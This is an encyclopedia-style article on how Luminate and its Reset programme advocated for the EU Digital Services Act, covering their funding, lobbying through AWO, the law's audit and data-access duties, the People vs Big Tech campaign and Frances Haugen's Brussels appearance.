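# Luminate's role in advocacy for the EU Digital Services Act

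## Luminate, Reset and the law they wanted to shape

Luminate is a philanthropic organisation that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam established in 2018. Between 2020 and 2022 it worked to strengthen the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law that sets duties for online services, with the heaviest on the largest platforms. Most of that work went through Reset, an advocacy and grantmaking programme that Luminate ran and funded with the Sandler Foundation, an American donor. Luminate and Reset wanted regulators to be able to inspect the algorithms that decide what people see online, and companies to limit the harm those algorithms do.

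How much credit Luminate and Reset can take for the final law is disputed. When Reset became independent in 2024, Luminate's chief executive, Stephen King, and Reset's chief executive, Ben Scott, published a joint statement that listed "supporting the passage" of the DSA among Reset's successes. But three EU institutions negotiated the text, and the platforms lobbied them. *Platform lobbying*, an academic study of the negotiations from 2019 to 2022, sorts the companies' methods into access lobbying, coalition building, stakeholder mobilisation, public relations and funding. Reset may therefore have had no influence on a clause that matches one of its demands, though its failed demands may still have shifted the compromise.

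### A grantmaker turns to advocacy

Luminate grew out of the governance and citizen engagement programme of Omidyar Network, the couple's older philanthropic organisation. King told the philanthropy magazine Alliance that this work had begun about ten years before the separation, mainly in the United States, with efforts to make government information public. Luminate stayed within The Omidyar Group, the umbrella for the couple's ventures. Civic Tech Guide's *Luminate* lists the organisation's four fields as civic empowerment, data and digital rights, financial transparency and independent media.

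Luminate's money comes from the Omidyars. In a profile on The Conversation, Luminate said it had so far given more than $414 million to 348 organisations in 17 countries. It funds both for-profit and non-profit organisations.

In 2020, halfway through its first four-year plan, Luminate announced that it would keep making grants with as few conditions as possible, but that it was also "taking stronger positions", advocating more directly for policies and playing a larger part in launching new organisations. It had already lobbied the Canadian government and run experiments to reduce the influence of disinformation during election campaigns. Reset was to take that work further with the Sandler Foundation's money and expertise. According to the announcement, Reset would be "run by Luminate and led by Ben Scott".

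### Reset and its founding funders

Scott had been Luminate's director of policy and advocacy. Before that, he had worked for Hillary Clinton at the US State Department, led the technology policy group of her 2016 presidential campaign and helped to run a Berlin think tank, Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. After the separation in 2024, Reset still described him as Luminate's policy and advocacy adviser.

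A press report on the launch, excerpted in Stanford CIS's *Former Clinton aide seeks to rewrite anti-tech lobbying rulebook*, called Reset a "lobbying shop" and put its funding from Luminate and the Sandler Foundation at up to a combined $10 million a year. The two donors also appear to have shared control. *Reset*, an unfriendly profile on InfluenceWatch, a website critical of left-leaning donors, describes a steering committee that they filled in equal parts. The profile cites Reset's own governance page for this.

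Sources differ slightly on when Reset began. Its *Algorithms, competition and consumer harm* (2021), a submission to Britain's competition regulator, gives March 2020 as the launch date. Later descriptions, such as Reset Tech's *Countering digital threats to society*, say it was created in 2019. Planning probably began in 2019 and public work in 2020. The company that housed Reset, Luminate Projects Limited, was not formed until 30 January 2020, according to the register data in Endole's *Luminate Projects Limited*.

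Policy Commons' *Reset* reproduces a self-description in which Reset called itself "a programme of Luminate Projects Limited", a UK company that Luminate owned. Reset stayed inside Luminate until 1 January 2024, more than a year after the DSA became law. Its lobbying and grants while the EU was writing the DSA therefore count as acts of a Luminate programme, led by a man who had come from Luminate's staff.

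Luminate was not Reset's only funder. The Sandler Foundation also funded Reset and seems to have helped direct it. King and Scott also name Omidyar Network, the Skoll Foundation and the Packard Foundation as supporters, but do not date their contributions. The full value of a Reset contract in Brussels from 2021 therefore cannot be attributed to Luminate.

Luminate also has its own team for digital threats, Luminate Strategic Initiatives, which handles policy, campaigns, partnerships and litigation, mainly in Europe. According to Luminate Strategic Initiatives' *Audited Report and Financial Statements* (2024), the company of that name was incorporated on 19 October 2021, three months before the European Parliament's main vote on the DSA, and its parent is Luminate Projects Limited. Reset and Luminate's own team were thus under the same company for a time, which makes them easy to confuse.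 Luminate Strategic Initiatives spent $125,848 in 2023 and $38,590 in 2024, but these figures are a poor guide to the team's size because other Luminate companies supply its staff and offices.

### From consultation to law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first draft of nearly every EU law. Before it drafted the Digital Services Act, its press release *Commission launches consultation to seek views on Digital Services Act package* (2020) invited individuals, businesses, platforms, academics and civil society groups to respond between 2 June and 8 September 2020. Reset was among those that sent detailed submissions. Respondents could argue for whatever they liked, but only the Commission could decide what went into the draft. It published its proposal on 15 December 2020.

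From then on, both the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council, where national ministers sit, could rewrite the proposal. In the Parliament, the Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee did most of the detailed work. Its members proposed and negotiated amendments during 2021, led by Christel Schaldemose, a Danish Social Democrat who, as rapporteur, was responsible for drafting the Parliament's version. Meanwhile, the governments worked on their own version. The Council of the European Union's *Timeline* lists a first debate among ministers on 27 May 2021 and an agreed position on 25 November.

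The full Parliament voted on 20 January 2022, which gave members outside the committee a chance to change the text. Rogal (2022), in *European Parliament adopts position on Digital Services Act*, reported 530 votes in favour, 78 against and 80 abstentions. The vote gave Parliament a mandate to negotiate, but the text had no legal force yet. In *EU Parliament approves its negotiating position on the DSA*, AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the use of algorithms, welcomed "crucial wins for civil society" in the text but warned that they might not reach the final law. It also noted that negotiators had already brokered significant changes in December.

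The bill then went to trilogue, the closed negotiation in which representatives of the Parliament and the Council, with the Commission, settle a final text. Outsiders could change the text only by persuading a participant or someone who instructed one. The talks ended in political agreement on 23 April 2022, as IRIS Merlin's *The European Parliament and EU member states reach an agreement* records.

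The Parliament and the Council still had to approve the deal. They could in principle have refused it, but reopening it would have meant renegotiating the whole bargain. The European Parliament (2022) adopted the agreed text on 5 July and stated that this position replaced its January amendments. An amendment that campaigners won in January is therefore evidence about the law only if its substance also appears in the July text. The Council approved the text on 4 October, and the presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 19 October 2022. It entered into force that November and has applied in full since 17 February 2024, with earlier dates for the largest platforms. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, still lists it as in force.

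### Four duties and one suspected platform

Suppose that, in the last weeks of an election campaign, journalists suspect a video platform of pushing false claims about the vote to people who never searched for them. The company's duties under the DSA depend first on the platform's size. Article 33 of the final *Digital Services Act* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2022) reserves the strictest duties for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. The Commission must also designate the service as a very large online platform, and the duties begin four months after it notifies the company. Suppose this platform has 60 million users and the four months have passed.

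Article 34 obliges the company to carry out a **systemic risk assessment** at least once a year, and before it introduces any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. The company must look for the spread of illegal content and for "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". The second duty matters here because false claims about elections are often legal. The company must also assess whether the design of its recommender system (the algorithm that selects and ranks what each user sees), its advertising or its content moderation makes the problem worse, and whether fake or automated accounts are exploiting the service. The assessment has to account for regional and linguistic differences, so a company that studied only its English-language videos would fall short if the falsehoods were spreading in Slovak.

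Once the company has identified the risk, Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against it. The article lists options, such as testing and adjusting the recommender system so that it stops favouring the videos, changing how advertisements appear, or clearly marking manipulated footage. The company chooses among them and has to consider how its choice affects freedom of expression and other fundamental rights. Neither article requires it to delete a false but legal video.

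Article 37 requires an outside organisation to check all this in an **independent audit** at least once a year, at the platform's expense. The auditor establishes whether the company met its duties under the DSA, such as whether it really examined the recommender system's part in spreading the claims and whether its countermeasures fit the risk it found. The auditor does not rule on whether the videos are true. The company must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer its questions. Because the company pays, the article adds safeguards. The fee may not depend on the result, the auditor may not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the preceding 12 months, and another auditor must take over after ten consecutive years.

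The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Any opinion other than "positive" comes with recommendations, and the company has one month to adopt a report on how it will respond. It may decline a recommendation, but must explain why and describe any alternative steps it has taken. Later Commission rules in EUR-Lex require the auditor to judge compliance with "a reasonable level of assurance", a financial auditing standard that means high but not absolute confidence. Under Article 42, the company must publish its risk assessment results, its countermeasures and the audit report within three months of receiving the audit. It may black out confidential information, but regulators get the full version.

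**Researcher data access**, in Article 40, lets people outside the company check its account. A university team could ask how often the recommender system showed the disputed videos to users who had not looked for them. The team applies to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base. It has to show that it belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. It must also disclose its funding, explain why it needs the data and commit to publishing its results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it grants the team "vetted researcher" status and sends the platform a request for the data.

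The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it does not have the data or because handing them over would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. Trade secrets are the obvious source of disputes, since a company can describe much of a recommender system as one.

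A second route, in Article 40(12), covers data that anyone can already see on the platform, such as public posts and view counts. Researchers at non-profit organisations also qualify, even without a university post, and the company must provide the data in real time where technically possible. This route is more useful for a campaign group with an analyst on its staff. The group could use the data to see how widely the false videos had spread, though not necessarily what the recommender system had contributed.

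The people watching the videos get less, mostly in the form of recommender transparency. Article 27, which also covers smaller online platforms, requires the company to set out in its terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of its recommender system: which criteria matter most in choosing what to suggest, and why they carry that weight. A user might learn that viewing time counts for more than upload date. Because this describes the system only in general, it may not tell a voter why a particular false video appeared in her feed. Article 38 is more practical for her, since it requires very large online platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict what she will like. She could switch, for example, to a chronological feed.

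## What Luminate's and Reset's own documents show

Reset asked for two of these duties, audits and data access, while the Commission was still drafting the law. In its 2020 update *Building our network of partners*, Reset wrote that it wanted the DSA to set a precedent on "access to data and audit/inspection regimes for digital media platforms". The update refers to the November 2020 US election as a future event, so it probably predates the Commission's proposal of 15 December.

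*We Are Reset*, a 12-page strategy paper, sets out the reasoning more fully. The paper is undated, but it mentions the Biden administration and a German election due in 2021, which puts it in early 2021. It is partly a pitch to other foundations, in which Reset offered to act as an "index fund" through which they could invest in the field without finding grantees themselves. The paper is therefore good evidence of what Reset wanted and how it worked, but weaker evidence of how well it was doing.

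### Regulation as the main lever

In its theory of change, Reset argued that only the state had enough power to discipline the richest companies in history, and that regulating their business model was the quickest route to systemic change. Reset called this model "surveillance commerce", in which platforms track users, predict what will hold their attention and sell that attention to advertisers, while the public suffers the resulting hate speech, disinformation and polarisation.

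Reset looked for places with governments willing to act, markets large enough to matter to the industry, and regulators and courts strong enough to enforce new rules. It chose the UK, the EU and Australia, where it thought it could achieve one of its main objectives within 12 to 24 months.

Reset's other work was meant to make regulation more likely or more effective. Public campaigns would give lawmakers the political backing to confront the companies. Research would supply evidence for lobbying, and new software would help gather it. When Reset invited technologists to apply for funding in 2020, it received almost 200 applications. One of the favourites was a project to detect when personal data was collected without permission, so that the findings could be used in future lawsuits. Litigation was also part of the plan because new European rules on collective redress would let large groups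 of users sue together, and a victory in court might push regulators elsewhere to act.

Reset's approach varied by country. In London, it judged that child safety moved the government more than political disinformation did, so it gave a grant to the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, and built a coalition with the foundation. In Canberra, it found few groups willing and able to engage a conservative government, and set up its own affiliate, Reset Australia. In Brussels, which was already full of organisations with competing priorities, it decided to stay in the background.

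### What Reset wanted the law to do

Reset called limits on collecting and using data the single most important policy for curbing the distortions of algorithmic amplification. Under its proposal, companies could collect and use only the data they needed for a specific service, with strict protection for information about race, health, political opinions, religion and sexuality. A video platform could take a subscriber's card details, for example, but could not track her across other websites to work out her politics. Its recommender system would then have less information about her to exploit.

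Reset proposed audits because outsiders had no data with which to check the companies' claims that they policed harmful content and guarded users' privacy. It wanted a comprehensive power of audit to establish whether a company described its own policies accurately and whether it complied with future rules on privacy, competition and liability. Reset compared this to the oversight of banks, drug makers and car manufacturers. The paper leaves open whether a regulator or a private firm would carry out the audits.

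The strategy paper does not list access to data as a separate demand, though the 2020 update puts it beside audits. The paper raises it in the case for audits and the plans for research. Reset argued for access more directly in its 2021 submission to Britain's competition regulator, which had noted a lack of empirical evidence about the harms of algorithms. Reset replied that platforms shared very little about their data, systems and users' experiences, so the lack of evidence was a poor guide to how much harm algorithms caused. By then, Reset had also written a paper on algorithm audits with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

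Reset's demand on liability went further. It argued that the law in most countries treated platforms as neutral and so left them free to profit from harmful content. It wanted "meaningful legal liability for the promotion of harmful content", so that companies would have to count the damage as a business cost. It targeted promotion because, for harmful but legal content, it preferred rules on design and features that worked "not through deletion but through controls on artificial amplification". Under such rules, the false election videos in the earlier example could stay online, but the platform would have to stop its recommender system from promoting them.

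This approach protects speech better than deletion does, but someone still has to decide what counts as harmful. The paper doesn't define "harmful", though it calls for enforcement that respects free expression. A company that feared liability might demote anything doubtful, including honest reporting about the false videos.

Reset also wanted online political advertisements to carry labels showing their origin, sponsor, funding and targeting, and it wanted tighter control of how parties use voter data. Platforms would have to detect foreign interference in elections early and notify affected users. Other demands, on competition law and the taxation of technology companies, lay largely outside the DSA.

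Luminate's own team had a similar agenda. Luminate says it aims to stop the tracking and targeting that artificially amplify harmful and illegal content, and to help end the automated promotion of content that is illegal, harmful or against a platform's terms.

Other organisations made some of the same demands, which makes it harder to trace the law back to Reset. AlgorithmWatch's *Our response to the European Commission's planned Digital Services Act*, submitted to the 2020 consultation, also recommended audits of algorithmic systems and a framework for data access. Its *Putting Meaningful Transparency at the Heart of the Digital Services Act* applauded European Parliament committees for stressing the need to audit algorithms, so some of the people Reset hoped to persuade already agreed with it. Liability is a better test of Reset's influence, because AlgorithmWatch wanted to keep the existing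 limits on platforms' liability.

### Behind the scenes in Brussels

AWO, a public interest law firm with a team in Brussels, represented Reset there. According to Reset's 2020 update, the firm's work included "direct lobbying", policy development and contact with important member states. In the strategy paper, Reset wrote that AWO presented its views to the Commission, the Parliament and the "European Council". The European Council is the summit of national leaders and does not negotiate legislation, so Reset probably meant the Council of the European Union.

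Reset chose to advise key EU offices "behind the scenes", and reported that it had "quietly established" itself as a valuable source for senior EU staff. It had also made detailed submissions to the consultations on the DSA and on the European Democracy Action Plan, which it expected to produce a non-binding code of conduct for platforms. Its formal advisers included Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Advising officials privately was a sensible way to influence a technical law, since they need expertise and may prefer to get it that way. But its effect is hard to verify. The paper names no official whom Reset advised and no passage that changed as a result.

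Reset also planned to work through national governments. It intended to hire staff in Berlin and Paris in 2021, partly because of the German and French governments' influence on Brussels. Public registers are of limited use for tracing this work. The EU Transparency Register covers who lobbies the EU institutions, on whose behalf and with what money, so it is the place to look for AWO's clients and lobbying resources. In Germany, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) shows that the company Reset Tech GmbH first registered on 18 July 2024, nearly two years after the DSA became law.

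Reset wrote in the strategy paper that "at this stage" it was "not making grants to Brussels NGOs", but that it would consider paying for things many groups needed, such as economic analysis, legislative drafting and meetings. If this is accurate, Reset had no Brussels grantees who could have led the early lobbying. A contractor and Reset's own staff did that work.

However, the sentence does not cover campaigners based elsewhere, and Reset had already formed a partnership in 2020 with SumOfUs, an international campaign group now called Ekō. It also does not cover Luminate's own grants or the pooled funds to which Luminate contributed. The phrase "at this stage" left Reset free to change course during 2021, when most of the amending took place.

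### The money

Reset's budget of up to $10 million a year had to cover every country and activity. The Benton Institute's *Ben Scott seeks to rewrite anti-tech lobbying rulebook* gives the same figure, but it summarises the article that Stanford CIS excerpted, so it does not confirm the figure independently. If Reset had split the full $10 million equally between work in the UK, the EU and Australia, and spent nothing on the United States, research or technology, each would have received about $3.3 million. Work in Brussels probably received less. Neither of Reset's documents gives AWO's fee.

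Luminate's direct grants are better documented, but most have only a loose connection to the DSA. Luminate's grants database records $950,000 for SumOfUs in 2022. SumOfUs placed itself "at the core of the People vs Big Tech movement", the network that campaigned on the DSA. The grant's stated purpose, however, was to mobilise Europeans to demand their rights under data protection law. Organisers hired for one campaign can help with another, so the money may well have strengthened the DSA campaign too. But the database gives only the year, and negotiators reached their deal on the DSA in April 2022, so a grant made that summer would have come too late to influence it.

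The same part of Luminate's database includes $1,365,455 for the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports lawsuits over digital rights, and $240,000 for Global Action Plan to bring environmental groups into "the campaign to fix Big Tech". EU DisinfoLab received $52,000 for a conference. The grant whose purpose was closest to the DSA negotiations went to Corporate Europe Observatory, for exposing technology companies' interference in EU decisions to help decision-makers resist their lobbying. Luminate's description of that grant does not mention the DSA.

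Some other apparent links are weak. Digital Action, which builds coalitions against digital threats, lists Luminate as one of its five funding partners, but the grant Luminate describes was for a global coalition around the 2024 elections. Another of the five, the Ford Foundation, approved $300,000 in core support for Digital Action in April 2021. Luminate's general grant to Global Witness was mainly for protecting land and environmental defenders. Its support for Access Now, a digital rights group with a Brussels team, concerned content moderation in Argentina.

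Luminate gave general support, at an unstated date, to Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, the Berlin think tank that Scott had helped to run. The think tank also sent the Commission its own views on the DSA, which appear in Interface's *Responses to the European Commission's consultation on the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2020). General support pays for an organisation's work as a whole, so the grant does not show that Luminate paid for this submission or influenced it.

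Luminate's *Alumni*, a list of former partners, includes the Irish Council for Civil Liberties but gives no dates or amounts. The list goes back to the Omidyar Network years, so the council's partnership may predate Luminate. The council is probably the unnamed "Irish civil liberties organization" with which Reset was planning a data protection case against Google.

### Pooled funds

AlgorithmWatch's *#governingplatforms* names Civitates, a fund that pools money from European foundations, as the funder of its Governing Platforms project. The European Policy Centre's *Governing platforms project* describes a plan to develop proposals for platform regulation with the people and groups concerned. Before the Commission published its draft of the DSA, the project argued for independent researchers' access to data. It also invited Margrethe Vestager, the Commission vice-president in charge of digital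 policy, to a public discussion.

Luminate contributed to Civitates. Eurodiaconia lists Luminate among the sixteen foundations that formed the fund, and ERSTE Stiftung, another contributor, lists it as a partner. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Civitates* records $700,000 from Luminate but gives no date. At the launch, Civitates expected to distribute €1 million for work on the digital public sphere, according to Fritt Ord's *Sixteen European philanthropy organisations join forces to create Civitates*. Civitates later announced €1.65 million for advocates in the same field and named the DSA among the laws at stake. Luminate therefore helped pay for a fund that supported DSA advocacy, but its share of any one project is unknown.

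Panoptykon, a Polish group that opposes intrusive surveillance, also received money from Civitates. In *Grantee Spotlight*, Panoptykon's president, Szymielewicz, recalled proposing a task force on recommender systems in 2022. The task force began to work properly only in 2023, when the issue was how to enforce the DSA.

The King Baudouin Foundation's *Strengthening the voice of civil society in debate on AI* names Luminate among the European AI Fund's ten supporters and announces €1.55 million for 16 organisations, including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Panoptykon, the Irish council and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups. These grants were for work on artificial intelligence and automated decisions, not the DSA. The fund's *Announcing our open call grantees* links Access Now's work to a forthcoming EU proposal on AI.

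| Organisation | Payer and form | Amount and date | Link to the DSA | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWO | Reset; contract | Amount not stated; 2020 | Lobbied EU institutions for Reset | Reset |
| SumOfUs (now Ekō) | Reset; partnership, terms not stated | Amount not stated; 2020 | Campaigned on the DSA | Reset |
| SumOfUs (now Ekō) | Luminate; grant | $950,000; 2022 | Indirect: grant for data protection campaigning | Luminate |
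| 5Rights Foundation | Reset; grant | Amount not stated; 2020 | None stated: grant for work in Britain | Reset |
| Digital Action | Luminate; grant | Amount not stated; probably 2023 | None stated: grant for the 2024 elections | Luminate |
| Corporate Europe Observatory | Luminate; grant | Amount not stated; probably 2022 | Indirect: exposing lobbying of the EU | Luminate |
| Digital Freedom Fund | Luminate; grant | $1,365,455; 2022 | Indirect: lawsuits on platform accountability | Luminate |
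| Global Action Plan | Luminate; grant | $240,000; 2022 | Indirect: recruiting environmental groups | Luminate |
| EU DisinfoLab | Luminate; grant | $52,000; 2022 | None stated: conference on disinformation | Luminate |
| Stiftung Neue Verantwortung | Luminate; general grant | Not stated | Responded to the DSA consultation | Luminate |
| Irish Council for Civil Liberties | Luminate; form not stated | Not stated | None stated | Luminate |
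| AlgorithmWatch | Civitates; pooled grant | Amount not stated; by 2020 | Governing Platforms project | AlgorithmWatch |
| Panoptykon | Civitates; pooled grant | Not stated | Recommender systems, mainly after the law passed | Szymielewicz |
| Access Now and EDRi | European AI Fund; pooled grants | Shares of €1.55 million; around the start of 2021 | None stated: grants for AI policy | King Baudouin Foundation |
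| Global Witness | Luminate; general grant | Amount not stated; probably 2023 | None stated: mainly land and environmental defenders | Luminate |

### A claim of success

In their 2024 statement, King and Scott modestly described Reset as "supporting" the DSA and Britain's Online Safety Act. The strategy paper and the contract with AWO confirm that description. The statement does not identify any article that Reset secured or any weakening amendment that it stopped. As heads of the two organisations, King and Scott also had an interest in a favourable account.

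Other funders made similar claims about the groups they supported. Civitates wrote that civil society had "contributed greatly" to shaping the EU's proposals on digital policy. The European AI Fund (2023) saw the "tangible impact" of a collective civil society voice in the adoption of the DSA, though its first grants had been for AI policy. Luminate paid into both funds, and the same campaigners appear on several funders' lists, so these statements don't independently confirm one another.

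Strategy papers and grant records can show what Luminate and Reset intended, whom they paid and how they worked, but not whether an official or a member of Parliament acted differently as a result. Better evidence of that would be a draft that changed after a meeting with AWO, or an account from someone who took part in the negotiations.

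## What the public campaign and press reports show

While AWO lobbied EU officials privately for Reset, People vs Big Tech campaigned publicly. According to *2021*, the network's review of its first six months, it began in June 2021, when twelve organisations met to agree on a common approach to the DSA. They thought specialists in Brussels were settling the law in debates too abstract for most people to follow, and they wanted to bring in citizens and groups from elsewhere.

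The founders rallied other groups around a short manifesto, the People's Declaration. Amnesty International's *The People's Declaration* lists three demands. The first, "Turn off the manipulation machine", was for platforms to make their recommender systems safer, give users real control over them and answer for any failure to do so. The second, "Stop surveillance for profit", was for an end to advertising based on tracking, and for people to be able to use a service without agreeing to profiling. The third, "Put people back in charge", was for stronger regulators with audit powers that companies could not game.

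Audits and limits on data collection were also among Reset's demands, but that overlap does not make the Declaration Reset's work.

An early version of the Declaration lists 34 signatories, which claimed to represent 25,823,881 people across the EU. By the end of 2021, the network counted 113 organisations from Britain and 23 of the 27 member states, with a combined 71 million members. That would equal about a sixth of the EU's population, but a person who belonged to Amnesty, Avaaz and SumOfUs could be counted three times. Few of these members had signed the Declaration themselves, so the totals are weak evidence of how many Europeans cared about the DSA. According to Ekō's *2021 Annual Report* (2021), more than 64,000 SumOfUs members signed it, out of more than 19 million worldwide, or about one in 300.

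### What Luminate paid for

The People vs Big Tech website credits Ekō (formerly SumOfUs) and Luminate Strategic Initiatives with supporting the site. Ekō's report for 2021 instead names Reset as Ekō's partner in launching it. Both accounts may be right. Reset was still part of Luminate at the time, and Luminate's own team, whose company was formed only in October 2021, could have taken over the support later. Luminate also supported the production of *The Tale of the Heckler*, a short film about harmful algorithms for any member of the network to use.

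The largest known payment is the $950,000 that Luminate committed to SumOfUs in 2022. The grant's title, "Sum of Us People vs Big Tech 2022/23 Funding", ties it to the network more closely than its description, which is about data protection rights. The grant ran for 14 months but may have started only after the DSA negotiations ended. Luminate lists no grant to SumOfUs for 2021, when the network formed, so any support at that time probably came through Reset. Another $1.75 million followed in 2023 and 2024, too late to affect the law.

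At least six of the 34 early signatories received a grant from Luminate or Reset at some point: SumOfUs, Global Witness, Corporate Europe Observatory, Global Action Plan, the 5Rights Foundation and The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers. Several of these grants came after the groups had signed, and most were for work other than the DSA. ImpactAlpha's *Luminate injects $4 million in anti-corruption organization Global Witness*, for instance, describes core funding to expand the group's investigations. But core funding can free other money for campaigning, so Luminate may have supported more of the DSA work than the grant descriptions suggest.

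### Polls, tweets and a letter to Macron

The network gave its members a shared hashtag and visual identity, and each group decided which actions to join. Global Witness set up an automated Twitter account that posted whenever an EU official met a big technology company. Other members turned a report on the industry's lobbying into a guide and sent it to every member of the European Parliament. SumOfUs publicised the report by placing a full-size bed outside the Commission's headquarters, with Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and EU officials pictured on the bedspread with money. People vs Big Tech highlighted the report's finding that industry lobbyists had taken 75% of high-level Commission meetings on the DSA and the Digital Markets Act.

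They also followed the parliamentary timetable closely. Before a vote in the Legal Affairs Committee, hundreds of people tweeted at its members in a coordinated burst. The network organised six joint letters in 2021. One of them, with EU DisinfoLab, opposed a proposed media exemption that would have limited what platforms could do about disinformation from media outlets.

In the days before the full Parliament voted on 20 January 2022, the campaign sent key members more than a thousand tweets in eight languages, and partner groups phoned and emailed members' offices. SumOfUs thought the number of tweets was far better than anyone had expected, but it was small for a movement that claimed 71 million people, and came to fewer than two for each of the 688 members who voted or abstained. The phone calls may have mattered more, but SumOfUs gave no figure for them. SumOfUs also counted a petition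 with more than 90,000 names among the campaign's achievements, but the petition supported technology whistleblowers rather than any clause in the bill.

Campaigners also commissioned polls on online advertising from YouGov, a polling company:

| Date | Commissioned by | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2021 | Global Witness | 2,034 regular social media users in France and Germany | 57% wanted no personalised advertisements |
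| January 2022 | Amnesty International and Global Witness | More than 600 leaders of small and medium-sized businesses in France and Germany | 79% wanted more regulation of how large platforms use personal data to target advertisements |
| March 2022 | People vs Big Tech | 1,023 adults in France | 70% supported a ban on using sensitive personal data to target advertisements |

Global Witness's first poll, which predates the network, found 74% support for independent audits of social media algorithms. This result is one of the few signs of public opinion on such audits, which Reset had sought to make mandatory.

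The business poll was a response to Facebook's argument that small companies needed targeted advertising to survive. People vs Big Tech's *Small Businesses Want EU to Get Tough on Big Tech Ads* publicised the results in the week of the Parliament's vote. In the poll, 69% of the business leaders felt they had no option but to advertise with the dominant platforms. Global Witness took this as evidence that businesses lacked alternatives, but it also confirms that they depended on the service, so the poll did not entirely refute Facebook's argument.

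The French poll was aimed at France's government, which held the presidency of the Council in early 2022 and therefore chaired the governments' side of the trilogue. People vs Big Tech's *Vast Majority of French People Do Not Want to be Targeted* reported that 70% of respondents favoured a ban, with 42% of all respondents strongly in favour and 10% strongly opposed. Sensitive data here meant information about such things as ethnicity, religion, health, sexual preferences and political opinions. The results gave campaigners a useful argument, but a poll that a campaign pays for during a negotiation is weak evidence of how much voters cared.

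Days later, the network used the poll in a letter to the French president, Emmanuel Macron. His digital minister, Cédric O, had just announced that the DSA would ban the use of sensitive data to target advertisements. According to People vs Big Tech's *Open Letter to President Macron re Sensitive Ads Ban in the DSA* (2022), the French presidency then weakened the provision and moved it to a recital, an explanatory passage that does not itself create a duty. The 39 organisations that signed the letter, dated 30 March, accused France of breaking its promise and asked for a ban that also covered inferences, such as guessing someone's religion from the pages they read.

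The campaigners evidently knew within days what was happening in a closed negotiation, which suggests a well-placed source. The letter is good evidence of access and coordination, but it cannot show whether Macron or his ministers changed their minds because of it. The European Parliament had originally proposed the ban, and its negotiators had their own reasons to insist on it.

### Frances Haugen comes to Brussels

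The campaign gained its most famous ally, Frances Haugen, in autumn 2021. She had been a product manager on a Facebook team that dealt with misinformation and election interference. Facebook closed the team after the 2020 US election, and Haugen contacted the Wall Street Journal. She eventually disclosed thousands of internal documents, many of which contradicted the company's public claims about its effects on users. The newspaper began publishing them in September, and on 5 October she testified before a US Senate committee.

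Haugen's European tour took her to the British Parliament on 25 October and to Brussels on 8 November, with appearances in France also planned for November. Members of People vs Big Tech organised stunts around the tour. Outside the British Parliament, SumOfUs put up a ten-foot figure of Zuckerberg surfing on a wave of cash. Before the Brussels hearing, it gave Haugen messages of support from its members. Three members of the European Parliament, Alexandra Geese, Paul Tang and Kim van Sparrentak, posed with text from the People's Declaration. Tang already belonged to a coalition against tracking-based advertising, so his photograph shows that SumOfUs could reach a sympathetic politician but is not evidence that it persuaded him.

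The Parliament's Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee, which was then amending the DSA, organised the hearing with five other committees. Fortune (2021) reported that Haugen appeared for three hours and told members that a good DSA could be "a game changer for the world".

Haugen wanted strong rules on transparency, oversight and enforcement. The European Parliament's *Frances Haugen to MEPs* records that she asked for companies to be required to publish data on matters such as how they rank content and handle advertising. She wanted a ban on "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users into choices they would not otherwise make, and thought named individuals, not committees, should answer for a company's decisions. She said Facebook could make its algorithms safer by limiting how often users could reshare a post and by supporting more languages. She also praised lawmakers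 for keeping the bill neutral about content and warned them against exemptions for media organisations and trade secrets.

People vs Big Tech was fighting both exemptions at the time. In *New evidence of Facebook harms must lead to greater oversight*, Luminate also called for rules that applied to a platform's design "regardless of what kind of speech it carries". Haugen's advice therefore suited her backers. But as a former Facebook product manager, she is unlikely to have needed a lobbyist to tell her that the company might use trade secrecy to withhold data.

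The committee had not yet voted, so there was still time to influence the bill, and the Parliament announced that Haugen's presentation would feed into its work. However, the Parliament did not link any amendment to her evidence. Members had asked her about risk assessments, researchers' access to data and a ban on targeted advertising, all of which were already under discussion.

### The dispute over her backers

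On 20 October 2021, between Haugen's appearances in Washington and London, Politico reported that Pierre Omidyar was helping to pay for her campaign. According to The Hill's summary, *Ebay founder funding Facebook whistleblower*, Omidyar had financially supported Haugen and the public relations operation around her, and Luminate was overseeing her press and government relations in Europe. Her American spokesman, Bill Burton, also ran public affairs for the Center for Humane Technology, another recipient of Omidyar's money.

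Reset was also involved. The reporter Ailan Evans, also drawing on Politico, wrote that Scott had been working with Haugen since shortly before her Senate testimony. Luminate's part in the tour is thus much better documented than its part in shaping any particular clause of the DSA. The Sandler Foundation, as Reset's co-funder, shares responsibility for Reset's role.

Politico also reported a $150,000 gift in 2020 to Whistleblower Aid, the non-profit that represented Haugen, but outlets that repeated the story disagree about the donor. The Hill names Omidyar, while Newser's *Frances Haugen's Fight Has a Billionaire Backer* (2021) names Luminate. Kennedy's *The founder of eBay is reportedly helping Frances Haugen take on Facebook* attributes the gift to "Omidyar's foundation" and mentions Luminate separately, which makes Newser's version doubtful. It would be safest to attribute the money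 to Omidyar and leave it out of Luminate's total. The gift may not have been meant for Haugen, since she contacted the Wall Street Journal only after the election in November 2020.

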